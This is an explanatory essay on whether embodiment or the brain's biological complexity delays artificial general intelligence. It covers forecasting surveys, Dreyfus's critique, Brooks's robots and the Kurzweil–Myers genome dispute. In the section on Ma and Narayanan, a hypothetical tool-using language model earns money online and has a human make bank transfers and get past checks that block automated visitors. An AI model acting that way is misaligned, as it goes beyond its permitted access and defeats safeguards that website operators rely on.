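# Embodiment and biological complexity as arguments against near-term artificial general intelligence

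## What the two arguments say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches skilled humans across most kinds of work. Forecasts of its arrival, called timelines, range from the next few years to never. Two kinds of argument support the later forecasts. The first, from embodiment, is that every creature people agree is intelligent has a body with which it senses, moves and stays alive, while a program on a server has none. The second, from biological complexity, is that engineers will need a very long time to match what the brain does because it is so much more intricate than any existing machine.

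Diario Libre's *¿Es necesario un cuerpo para que la IA piense como un humano?* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, presents the hypothesis that AI will come close to human intelligence only if it has a body that interacts with the physical world. Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog post, cites the brain's complexity and plasticity against former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast that leading laboratories may set off an unstoppable cascade of AI progress by 2027.

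### AGI with and without physical work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote this as one of many definitions that they think mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI. The definition is also unclear about physical work, because bricklaying and nursing are economically valuable, but the charter leaves open whether a system that can do neither could still qualify.

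Some other definitions of AGI leave out physical work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weights them equally. The scale excludes motor skill and touch because it is meant to test the mind, not the limbs and sense organs. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 did worst at storing new long-term memories, scoring zero out of ten points.

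A survey of 2026 attaches a date to a definition of the same kind. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers answered questions between 20 April and 11 May, alongside superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). AGI in this survey meant a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

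- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job, with 2025 performance as the bar.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The experts' median year of 2050 is easy to misquote because it is conditional. Panelists first gave a probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI in this sense exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then named years on the assumption that this would happen. The median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. A forecaster with the experts' median views would therefore put an unconditional 40% on AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching even odds between those years.

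The panel may also be slow to adjust. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's publication on a late 2025 survey, AI models had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These results count against the panel's short-range forecasts. It is less clear how much they count against the 2050 forecast, because outperforming professionals in every desk occupation is a much broader achievement than completing software tasks.

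In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, an essay for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that because there is no agreed test for AGI, recognizing it will depend on a rough consensus among experts. Superhuman chess did not produce that consensus, and neither did high marks in law and mathematics examinations. Text-based tests of common sense might persuade some people, but Tan and Jaiswal believe most discerning researchers would hold out until an AI system had successfully controlled a robot for an extended period in live, uncontrolled surroundings.

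They expect the objection that walking and grasping belong to robotics and not to AGI. They answer that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract planning, and that decades of early AI research showed how much such abstractions leave out. Planning also depends on the body, since a route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor will bear the load.

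The point about planning shows only that a general system must understand physical constraints, not that it must have a body. The point about consensus concerns whether observers are persuaded, and a system may have an ability before they recognize it. Experts also disagree more than the essay suggests. The definition that gives no marks for motor skill has more than thirty authors, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

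*Physical AI* (2026) avoids part of the dispute by reserving the term "physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world. Without such a label, two forecasters who agree about the technology can still give different dates. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics lags, so the AGI definition on the forecasting site Metaculus could be harder to meet than a standard based on remote work.

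### Embodiment, grounding, agency and complexity

Embodiment, in the plain sense used by *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), means having a physical body that can sense and move. Tan and Jaiswal also count virtual environments, so a simulated robot in a simulated kitchen is embodied. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a much stricter notion, in which a creature's biological substrate, with its metabolic demands and physical limits, is part of its intelligence. A factory robot is embodied in the plain sense but doesn't meet this stricter standard. The choice of definition matters to the claim that AGI needs embodiment, because developers already have simulated robots and factory robots but haven't built a living machine.

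Grounding is the link between a symbol and what it refers to outside the system of symbols. For most people, the word "glass" connects to things they have held, filled and dropped. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a body provides grounding, but that a program can also ground its symbols by acting in a digital environment that responds consistently.

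They define an agent broadly, as anything that senses an environment and acts on it in a continuous loop, in which each output affects later inputs. A program that browses the web qualifies. Some biologists and philosophers reserve the word "agency" for living things, whose goals arise from keeping themselves alive. This stronger capacity is called organismic agency.

Biological complexity is the amount of working detail in a nervous system. It includes the number of cells and connections, the chemistry inside each cell, the glial cells that surround the neurons, and the brain's ability to give tissue a new function after damage. Artificial neural networks imitate the connections and their strengths but leave out nearly everything else. The main dispute is whether intelligence depends on the omitted details or whether they matter only to how a biological brain works.

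### The common form and its two conditions

The arguments from embodiment and biological complexity have the same structure. The premises are that bodies or brains have some property X, that AGI needs X, and that machines will not have X soon. The conclusion is that AGI is not near. X may be a metabolism, a pair of hands, a childhood spent among physical objects, or the chemistry of a synapse.

Writers often state only the first step, that brains have X and machines do not, and leave the harder steps to the reader. Kokotajlo points out in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that they must also show that AGI requires X (the necessity condition) and that machines are unlikely to acquire X soon, even as computers and models grow (the delay condition).

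An argument against near-term artificial general intelligence must show both that a property is necessary and that machines will take a long time to acquire it. Machines will probably go a long time without bones that heal themselves, but no one thinks competent legal advice requires them, so that property meets the delay condition but not the necessity condition. Long-term memory is necessary under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, since a system cannot reach a full score without it, but GPT-5's score of zero on memory does not indicate how many years the problem will take to solve.

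Kokotajlo sketches an argument from data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, that addresses both conditions. Some jobs, such as call-centre work and truck driving, supply plenty of data, but AI that could do only those would not transform the economy. Managing a corporation or designing a new chip supplies much less, so an AI that learned slowly would make expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it acquired them. AI that transforms the economy therefore probably has to learn about as efficiently as people do. The argument for delay is that researchers have tried for decades to match human efficiency without success. Larger networks do learn from fewer examples, but if the trend holds, even networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still learn less efficiently than humans. Kokotajlo considers this a good argument but does not accept it, because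 he had not checked its premises and suspected that some were false.

### Four claims about bodies

The sentence "AGI needs a body" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

One claim is that having a body is part of thinking itself. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. The paper's reasons are that the only agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans. On this account, language models may already show simulated general intelligence, but actual general intelligence still requires a body.

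The agreed examples are a weak sample because they all come from evolution on one planet and share many features besides bodies, such as being made of cells. Ma and Narayanan make the same objection, arguing that although all known intelligent agents are organisms, this does not show that they had to be. *What General Intelligence Requires* finds convergent evidence that human concepts rest on sensing and moving, but judges that it goes beyond the evidence to claim that no disembodied system can be generally intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes a similar position, treating the body as indispensable for understanding human intelligence but not tying intelligence in general to any particular body.

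Ma and Narayanan also offer a positive case. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and argue that an agent without a body can have all four. They give the example of a language model with tools and a memory that tries to earn a certain sum of money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each method earns, and directs a cooperative human to make bank transfers or get past checks that block automated visitors. The human contributes no ideas but provides an identity and a body when a website requires them. Much of the conclusion follows from the choice of these four properties, and Ma and Narayanan grant that other definitions could lead to different conclusions.

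A different claim is that learning to think requires a body, whether or not thinking requires one afterwards. Rafael Tamames, a technologist quoted in Diario Libre, gives the example of a child who knows that a glass will fall when someone lets go of it. He says the child learned this by living among objects, while AI systems lack such intuitive knowledge because they learn from static data. However, the common-sense questions in *A Definition of AGI* include one about dropping a glass bottle on concrete, and GPT-4 received full marks for common sense, so a model can answer that question without physical experience of bottles.

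Tan and Jaiswal would not be satisfied by a test of familiar facts. Whether a dropped glass cup breaks, for example, depends on gravity, the hardness of the surface it lands on and the kind of glass, but a question in words already specifies most of these conditions for the person answering. They would instead test unfamiliar situations, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a sufficiently rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. This suggests that embodiment is the quicker route, but it does not show that embodiment is necessary.

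Some people who argue from embodiment mean only that the term AGI should cover physical skill. No experiment could refute this, because it is a choice of definition, but it matters economically. Industries that depend heavily on physical labour make up more than a quarter of US GDP, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. One participant also argues, while calling the argument handwaving, that capable robots might follow within a few years of AI that handles most knowledge work, because such AI would speed up the development of robotics software and investors would fund the rest.

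The most sweeping claim is that no computer could ever have general intelligence. *Раскрыта черта ИИ, которая не даст ему сравняться с человеческим разумом*, a Russian news item from Rambler, reports a version by Peter Denning, a professor who wrote a book on what he considers Alan Turing's errors. Denning argues that computation requires someone to encode data and instructions in physical forms that a machine can recognise. Tacit knowledge, which includes common sense, practised skill and a feel for one's culture, is hard to encode without losing meaning. He holds that it resides in the body and that nobody knows what to measure there to extract it. Yet he also expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people will be unable to read. If they can, people's inability to write such knowledge down does not prevent a machine from having it. Denning could still claim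 that a machine's tacit knowledge would differ from a human's, but a definition of AGI based on performance does not require the two to match.

These claims affect the date of AGI in different ways. Suppose that in 2035 a company sells a system that runs entirely on servers, meets both of the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria and cannot pick up a glass. Someone who includes bodily skill in the definition of AGI will agree with the institute about every fact but say that AGI has not arrived, and will wait for better robots. If learning to think takes a body, the developers must have given the system bodily experience during training, from robots or a simulator. The date then depended on how soon they could do this once, because they could copy the result to any number of machines. Someone who thinks that a body is part of thinking may have predicted that no such system would appear,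 and would have been wrong. Or she may say that the system does the work without thinking, but then her view never affected the institute's date, because the criteria cover only tasks and costs. Denning, who offers no later date, would face the same choice.

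## Dreyfus's critique and Brooks's insect robots

The claim that intelligent machines need bodies entered the debate about AI largely through Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the research institute RAND Corporation, he compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. The programs he criticized worked from explicit facts and rules. They searched through possible steps towards a goal, using rules of thumb called heuristics to shorten the search. Dreyfus argued that people do not think this way and that programs that did were close to their limit. In a 1972 book, he gave the human body as the reason.

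### Relevance as a bodily skill

Dreyfus's clearest example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually goes by the horse's age, its past performance and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program would never finish if it examined every fact that might matter, but if it leaves out whole classes of facts, it will sometimes miss the one that counts. Adding a rule for picking out relevant facts doesn't help, because the program then needs another rule to determine when that rule applies, and so on without end. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, which some biologists now cite in arguing that only organisms can be agents.

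Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, extends the example, drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor. A bettor reads in the obituary column that the jockey's mother died yesterday, and bets against what past form suggests. Nobody would have listed the fact that people do badly after a bereavement as a fact about horse racing. The bettor sees that the death could hurt the jockey's chances because he has a general sense of what it is to strain to win. A program without that sense would have to weigh the death alongside irrelevant facts, such as the jockey's second cousin having become a dogcatcher.

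Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus traced this general sense to the body. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over, and Dreyfus denied that the driver then keeps following the same rules unconsciously. He thought perception was a similar skill. Someone who drinks milk while expecting water tastes neither at first, because the taste depends on what the drinker expects of the whole mouthful. These expectations are partly indefinite, and they carry over from one sense or limb to another. Dreyfus held that a digital computer cannot have them, because every item of its data must be definite. He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent with a body, provided that its components were sufficiently like those of a human being, but he objected to controlling such a body with a digital computer.

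Dreyfus's argument addresses both the necessity condition and the delay condition. He argued that intelligence requires a sense of relevance that only a skilled body supplies, and that the only general-purpose computers anyone could design were of the wrong type. The weak step is the inference that any machine must find what is relevant in the same way people do.

Papert, a colleague of Dreyfus's at MIT, attacks this step in his memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argues that human bettors also overlook decisive facts, so Dreyfus was faulting machines for lacking a superhuman ability. Papert adds that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. This second objection applies to the delay condition, and it has become stronger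 as computers have grown.

Speech recognition is a fair test of Dreyfus's critique because he discussed it at length. The recognisers of his day could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns. He thought further progress unlikely, since listeners hear the same sound waves as different phonemes depending on the meaning they expect. He was right that context matters, but phones, which have digital processors and no body, can now take dictation from new speakers. Their neural networks learned from recordings and text which sounds and words tend to go together.

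It is less clear whether Dreyfus ever aimed his critique at neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In one essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguish a school of early AI that used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence from another that used statistics and took learning as its model. In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus also quotes with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), Dreyfus grants that simulated neural networks share some important features of bodily skill as Merleau-Ponty described it.

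A language model avoids the horse-race dilemma without a body. Training adjusts the strengths of billions of connections. When the model reads an obituary together with a question about a race, those strengths determine how much each word affects the answer, so the model has no list of labelled facts to scan. It can misjudge what matters, as a bettor can. Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules has therefore held up much better than his claim that only a body could replace them.

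### How the chess remarks fared

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus replied in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also reported that in 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program by Simon and his colleagues.

Dreyfus based his explanation on what players say as they think aloud. One player notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". A human player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so she cannot have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. If she had done so unconsciously, Dreyfus asked, why would she then switch to counting slowly and consciously? He inferred that good chess requires both abilities and that computers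 can only count out.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack VI, a chess program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt. The game record *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* shows that Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. According to ChessBase, the program also beat a player rated 1500 that year and played at about the level of a local club member. When a newsletter reprinted the game above his line about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert asked whether he would have stated it had he known a strong program was about to appear.

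Popular accounts simplify the story. *MacHack Attack*, a chess history, says Dreyfus asserted that no program could beat a ten-year-old, but his 1965 paper says only that one program had lost to a ten-year-old. Dreyfus was also not a strong opponent, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur.

However, the paper does predict that in chess, because heuristics discard some good moves, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". Dreyfus allowed that for chess this was a practical obstacle and not one of principle. IBM's Deep Blue overcame it in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by counting out moves on an enormous scale. So Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's date, and his description of human players may well be correct, but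 he was wrong to think that a machine had to play like them to win.

Later programs acquired something like zeroing in as well. Wollowski (2024) checks Dreyfus's examples against newer systems in a set of lecture slides, *Alchemy and AI*, and points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero judges board positions by pattern recognition. Dreyfus had classed Go, like chess, among the games that require global intuition, and AlphaGo Zero learned it by playing against itself.

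### Genghis and the subsumption architecture

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also thought that AI had begun in the wrong place, but he responded by building machines. Robots of the 1970s and early 1980s usually built an internal model of their surroundings from sensor data, used it to plan a series of actions, and then carried out the plan. This was slow, and the plan failed if the world changed in the meantime. Brooks (1991) argues in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the design of computers was partly to blame, because it had led researchers to a picture of thought quite unlike intelligence in animals.

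Brooks introduced his alternative, the subsumption architecture, in a 1986 paper. The designer first builds a complete robot that does one simple thing, such as avoiding obstacles, and tests it in the real world. She then adds a layer for another behavior, such as wandering, without taking the existing one apart. Each layer consists of small machines that have a few internal states and timers and send one another short messages. A higher layer can block or replace messages in a lower layer. Otherwise the lower layer keeps running, so if the higher layer fails, the robot still avoids obstacles.

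Genghis, a six-legged robot that Brooks described in 1989, shows how this works. It weighed about a kilogram and had two motors per leg, one to swing it and one to lift it. Fifty-seven of the small machines controlled it, in eight layers:

1. Standing: each leg moves to a set position and holds it, so the robot stands up.
2. Simple walking: any leg that is in the air swings forward, and all the legs on the ground shift back a little to compensate, which pushes the body forward. One machine tells the legs when to lift, and changing its sequence changes the gait.
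3. Force balancing: a leg that meets too much resistance as it comes down gives way slightly, which keeps the body steadier on rough ground.
4. Leg lifting: a leg that hits something on its forward swing lifts higher on later steps.
5. Whiskers: two feelers at the front detect an obstacle early, so the front legs lift before they strike it.
6. Pitch stabilisation: when the body tips forwards or backwards, this layer switches off some of the force balancing so that the legs stiffen.
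7. Prowling: heat sensors hold back the walking layer until something warm moves nearby.
8. Steered prowling: the legs on one side take shorter strokes, which turns the robot towards the source of heat.

Genghis looked like an insect stalking people around a laboratory, but it had no map or stored description of a person, and none of its machines contained a plan to follow anyone. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) generalises from robots like this one, which ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. He reports that each layer connected sensing directly to action, so the robots had no central system where perception ended and decision began. Brooks held that the world can serve as its own model, since a robot can use its sensors to find a wall when it needs to.

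Brooks did not claim to have proved that the method would scale. A later history of the work, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as saying that useful behaviour should emerge as simple parts interact, but that there is "no a priori guarantee that this will always work". The case for going from insects to people rested on another argument.

### The argument from evolutionary time

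Brooks used the history of life to judge which abilities were hard to achieve. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates about 550 million, insects 450 million, mammals 250 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old, and the kind of expert knowledge that AI researchers were then putting into programs goes back only a few centuries. Nearly all of evolutionary time therefore went into developing creatures that could move about, sense their surroundings and stay alive. Brooks concluded that these abilities were the hard part, and that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature has them.

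By these dates, humans have existed for less than a tenth of one percent of the history of life. That comparison exaggerates the point, because living things were single cells for most of that history, and the slow evolution of cell chemistry reveals little about how hard it is to see or walk. A fairer comparison starts with the first vertebrates. Humans have existed for a little under half a percent of that time, which is still a small enough share to support Brooks's argument.

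Inferring a trait's difficulty from the time it took to evolve is harder to justify. Reasoning may have appeared late because natural selection did not favour it earlier, since algebra would not have helped most animals leave offspring. It may also have appeared late because it is improbable, in which case it would be the hard part. The title of Brooks's 1990 paper, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, refers to the point that an animal can be intelligent without manipulating symbols. But elephants have had excellent senses and mobility for millions of years, so by his argument they should have evolved symbolic reasoning easily.

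Moravec's paradox resembles the evolutionary argument and draws on the same history. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He suggested that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain about a billion years of evolutionary experience, whereas abstract thought is a recent trick that people have not yet mastered. Dreyfus had already noted in 1972 that computers did best at the "higher" functions once thought uniquely human and worst at abilities that people share with animals, such as pattern recognition.

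Moravec's observation is only about which tasks are harder for machines. Brooks adds that reasoning has to be built on top of perception and movement. The evidence for Moravec's paradox does not support Brooks's claim and may count against it, since a program that plays good checkers does some reasoning without being able to see or walk.

### Kirsh's reply and the robot Cog

*Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, a reply by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, appeared in the same journal issue as Brooks's 1991 paper on representation. Kirsh accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without thinking if its senses are tuned to the right features of its surroundings. But he argued that adding more layers of such behavior would not lead to human abilities, because those abilities require concepts, which reactions to the present scene cannot replace.

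Kirsh's argument rests on the information that a task requires. Genghis could respond to a warm body because the heat reached its sensors, but someone who packs a coat for a trip to a colder country is responding to weather they cannot yet feel. Cooking from a new recipe or guessing what a rival will do next also depends on things that are absent or have not happened. A concept lets a creature treat different sights as the same thing, keep track of that thing when it is out of view, and apply what it learned in one place somewhere else. Without concepts, the designer would need a separate reaction for every combination of circumstances, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Kirsh holds that concepts either make some kinds of perception, learning and control possible or greatly reduce the computation they need.

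Kirsh's objection applies to Brooks's forecast, not to his account of insects. If Kirsh is right, reasoning needs machinery of its own and won't come easily once the rest is in place. The success of Genghis is no evidence that this machinery is simple.

In 1993 Brooks began building Cog, a humanoid robot that might have answered Dreyfus's critique. It had a head, a torso and two arms, and was fixed to a stand because it had no legs. Brooks and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein reasoned that human concepts grow out of bodily experience, so a machine would need a humanlike body to think like a person. They planned for Cog to develop as an infant does, by handling objects and interacting with people, and hoped it would reach higher abilities within about five years.

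Over a decade, Cog learned to follow moving things with its eyes and to reach for what it saw. It could turn a crank, play with a Slinky, and poke at objects to find their boundaries. It did not acquire language or anything like the general understanding of a small child. The project ended in 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

Cog was Brooks's best attempt to get from sensing and acting to reasoning, but it did not get past abilities that infants have before they speak. This counts against the claim that reasoning follows easily from sensing and acting. The claim that intelligence needs a body could still be true, since Cog's computers, motors and learning methods may have been too weak.

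### Language models and the order of difficulty

Developers built language models in the opposite order, training them on text first and adding images, tools and robot arms later, if at all. GPT-4 earned its full marks for common sense without ever having controlled a body. In May 2024, Wollowski judged that neural networks outperformed humans in games, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. The exception was problem solving, but in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

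A defender of Brooks can reply that the text came from people with bodies. On this view, evolution and childhood solved the hard problems, and the models learned some of the results from what people wrote down. The reply is plausible, but it abandons the argument that the need for embodiment will delay artificial general intelligence. If machines can learn the results of bodily experience from human writing, their developers need not repeat 550 million years of evolution, or even one childhood, before building a system that reasons.

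Another reply is that language models lack something essential despite their results. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, credit Brooks as an early advocate of embodiment and argue that it is a necessary step towards AGI. They object that large models are static once trained and cannot properly care about the truth, and so have no reason to seek information that would correct them. GPT-5's failure to store new memories fits the first complaint. But Paolo and colleagues also count an internet router as embodied if it senses network traffic and adapts to it, and a requirement that a router can meet is unlikely to delay AGI for long. They also suggest that language models could serve as groundwork for embodied agents. Although they share Brooks's goal, this reverses his order, since reasoning would come before the body.

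Perception and movement have remained difficult, as Moravec's paradox predicts. Brooks argued in 2025 that the humanoid robots then in development would not learn to use their hands as people do. He may be right, but his evolutionary premise suggests an early date for some kinds of AGI. If reasoning is easier than movement, machines may reason well long before they move well. The premise supports a late date for a system that must also lay bricks and nurse patients, but it suggests that a system limited to desk work, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, doesn't need the hardest abilities.

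Simon had already drawn this conclusion in the 1960s. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that engineers would automate a flexible central nervous system long before flexible senses, hands or legs. Simon also expected that by the 1980s machines would do any work a man can do. He seems to have been right about the order but was badly wrong about the date, because knowing that reasoning is easier than movement does not show how hard reasoning is.

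## Paul Allen's complexity brake and the comparison with flight

Simon's missed deadline shows how easily experts can underestimate the difficulty of building a machine that reasons. One way to estimate that difficulty is to study the human brain. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that the brain is so intricate that machines will not match it for a very long time. Allen co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute in Seattle, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him.

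Allen and Greaves were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a "singularity" by 2045, meaning a point at which machines, improving at an accelerating rate, surpass all human abilities. Kurzweil based the date on computing power, because chips had been getting exponentially faster and cheaper for decades and he held that the rate of growth was itself growing. Allen and Greaves replied that a faster chip only runs the same software faster. A singularity would also need far more intelligent software, and they thought nobody could write it without first understanding how people think.

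### The complexity brake

The essay considers three ways to get the software, according to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*:

- Scientists come to understand the brain in detail, and programmers apply what they have learned.
- Engineers find a way to duplicate brains.
- Engineers build something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

Allen and Greaves expected the scientific work to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and must keep extending their theories, so each advance takes more work. The brain is an extreme case. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but Allen and Greaves held that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, and that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the closer they look.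 Discoveries also come irregularly, and a new theory can reopen questions that researchers thought they had settled.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that copying a brain might avoid the problem, because scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered this argument with a comparison to birds. They wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together. Later attempts to simulate the nervous systems of small animals have had mixed results.

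On building AI from scratch, Allen and Greaves pointed out that the AI programs of their day were narrow. A program that played excellent chess could not apply that skill to any other game. A medical program with a vast store of facts about the human body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They concluded: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

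Most of the argument depends on that sentence. If it is true, building AGI from scratch also requires brain science, so the complexity brake slows every route. This is the argument's necessity condition, which it needs in addition to the delay condition supplied by the brake. But the evidence for the sentence's claim is thin. The failure of earlier programs to generalise shows only that their designers had not found a good method, not that the method had to come from a theory of human thought.

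### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying, since the essay cites only an earlier article. He also disputed the claim that software improves slowly. On one benchmark problem in production planning, computers in 2003 found the solution about 43 million times faster than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But mathematicians already knew exactly what counted as a solution to that problem, while nobody had so exact a description of general intelligence.

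His reply to the claim about the brain's intricacy was that the genome sets an upper limit on it. Kurzweil had made the same argument in 2010, when the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed with its conclusion. It runs as follows:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take four values and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. This is less than one gigabyte.
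2. Much of the genome is repetitive. Kurzweil estimates that compression without any loss of information would reduce it to about 50 million bytes.
3. He assigns half of this to the brain. The resulting 25 million bytes are equivalent to about a million lines of code.

The genome's uncompressed size, 750 million bytes, is well established, while its compressed size and the brain's share of it are Kurzweil's estimates. His point holds even if both estimates are far too low. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections. Identifying the neuron at the end of each connection takes about 36 bits, so a full list would take about 450 trillion bytes, or about 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. The genome therefore cannot list each connection, and cells must build most of the brain by repeatedly applying a smaller set of rules. Kurzweil's example is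 the cerebellum, a region involved in skills such as catching a ball, where by his count a module of four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times.

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, had attacked this argument in 2010 in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He objected that a genome does not describe a brain. It contains the sequences for proteins, along with regulatory stretches that affect when cells make them. The brain then forms as several hundred billion cells interact, and what each cell does depends on its history and surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimates would take up about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's method. Biologists could not tell from its sequence what it does. They had to find out by experiment that it acts on other proteins to help control how fast cells multiply.

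Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He wanted to study brains directly, and used the genome only to show that the design could not need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejected this version as well. He argued that if a small seed starts a process and later interactions add information, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor, for instance, does not measure the information in the games that run on it.

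The processor comparison helps Kurzweil more than Myers intended. Games are added to a chip from outside, much as a person's brain gains what it learns from experience. Kurzweil accepted that learning adds a great deal, but pointed out that AI systems can learn too. Myers has a stronger argument about development. Kurzweil's limit applies to the length of the instructions for growing a brain, and it assumes a living cell to carry them out. An engineer has no such cell and would have to find a substitute for its chemistry. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger makes a related point in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, arguing that the only way to get from the genes to the finished wiring is through growth.

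A short set of instructions can also take a very long time to find, like the code to a safe. The genome limit therefore weakens the claim that the brain's design is too large for people to handle, but it doesn't show when they will have worked it out. Myers made this complaint about Kurzweil's whole method. Kurzweil never measured how much neuroscientists knew or still had to learn, so calling their progress "exponential" could not show when they would finish. Allen and Greaves are open to the same complaint, because they gave no measure of how strongly the brake acts and so could not show that it would hold until 2045.

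Language models have since provided examples for both sides of the dispute. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a deliberately short program, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code. Training on billions of words sets 124 million numbers that no programmer chose and that researchers can only partly interpret. The trained model is complicated and useful, as Kurzweil would expect from short instructions and a lot of experience, but reading the 600 lines does not reveal what it can do, as Myers would expect. The program is also short only because it relies on large software libraries, much as a genome relies on a cell.

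### Building without understanding

AI developers built their systems from scratch. In 2012, a year after the essay, a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon adopted neural networks for speech and translation as well. The idea of computing with networks of simplified neurons dates from the 1940s. Progress after 2012 came mostly from faster chips, more data and better training methods, and new discoveries about the brain contributed little.

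Biology still supplied the starting point. On the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, Hiesinger says that most AI researchers wanted nothing to do with neurobiology for decades, but then succeeded with the most brain-like approach so far. Developers seem to have needed one coarse idea from brain science rather than the detailed theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves had in mind.

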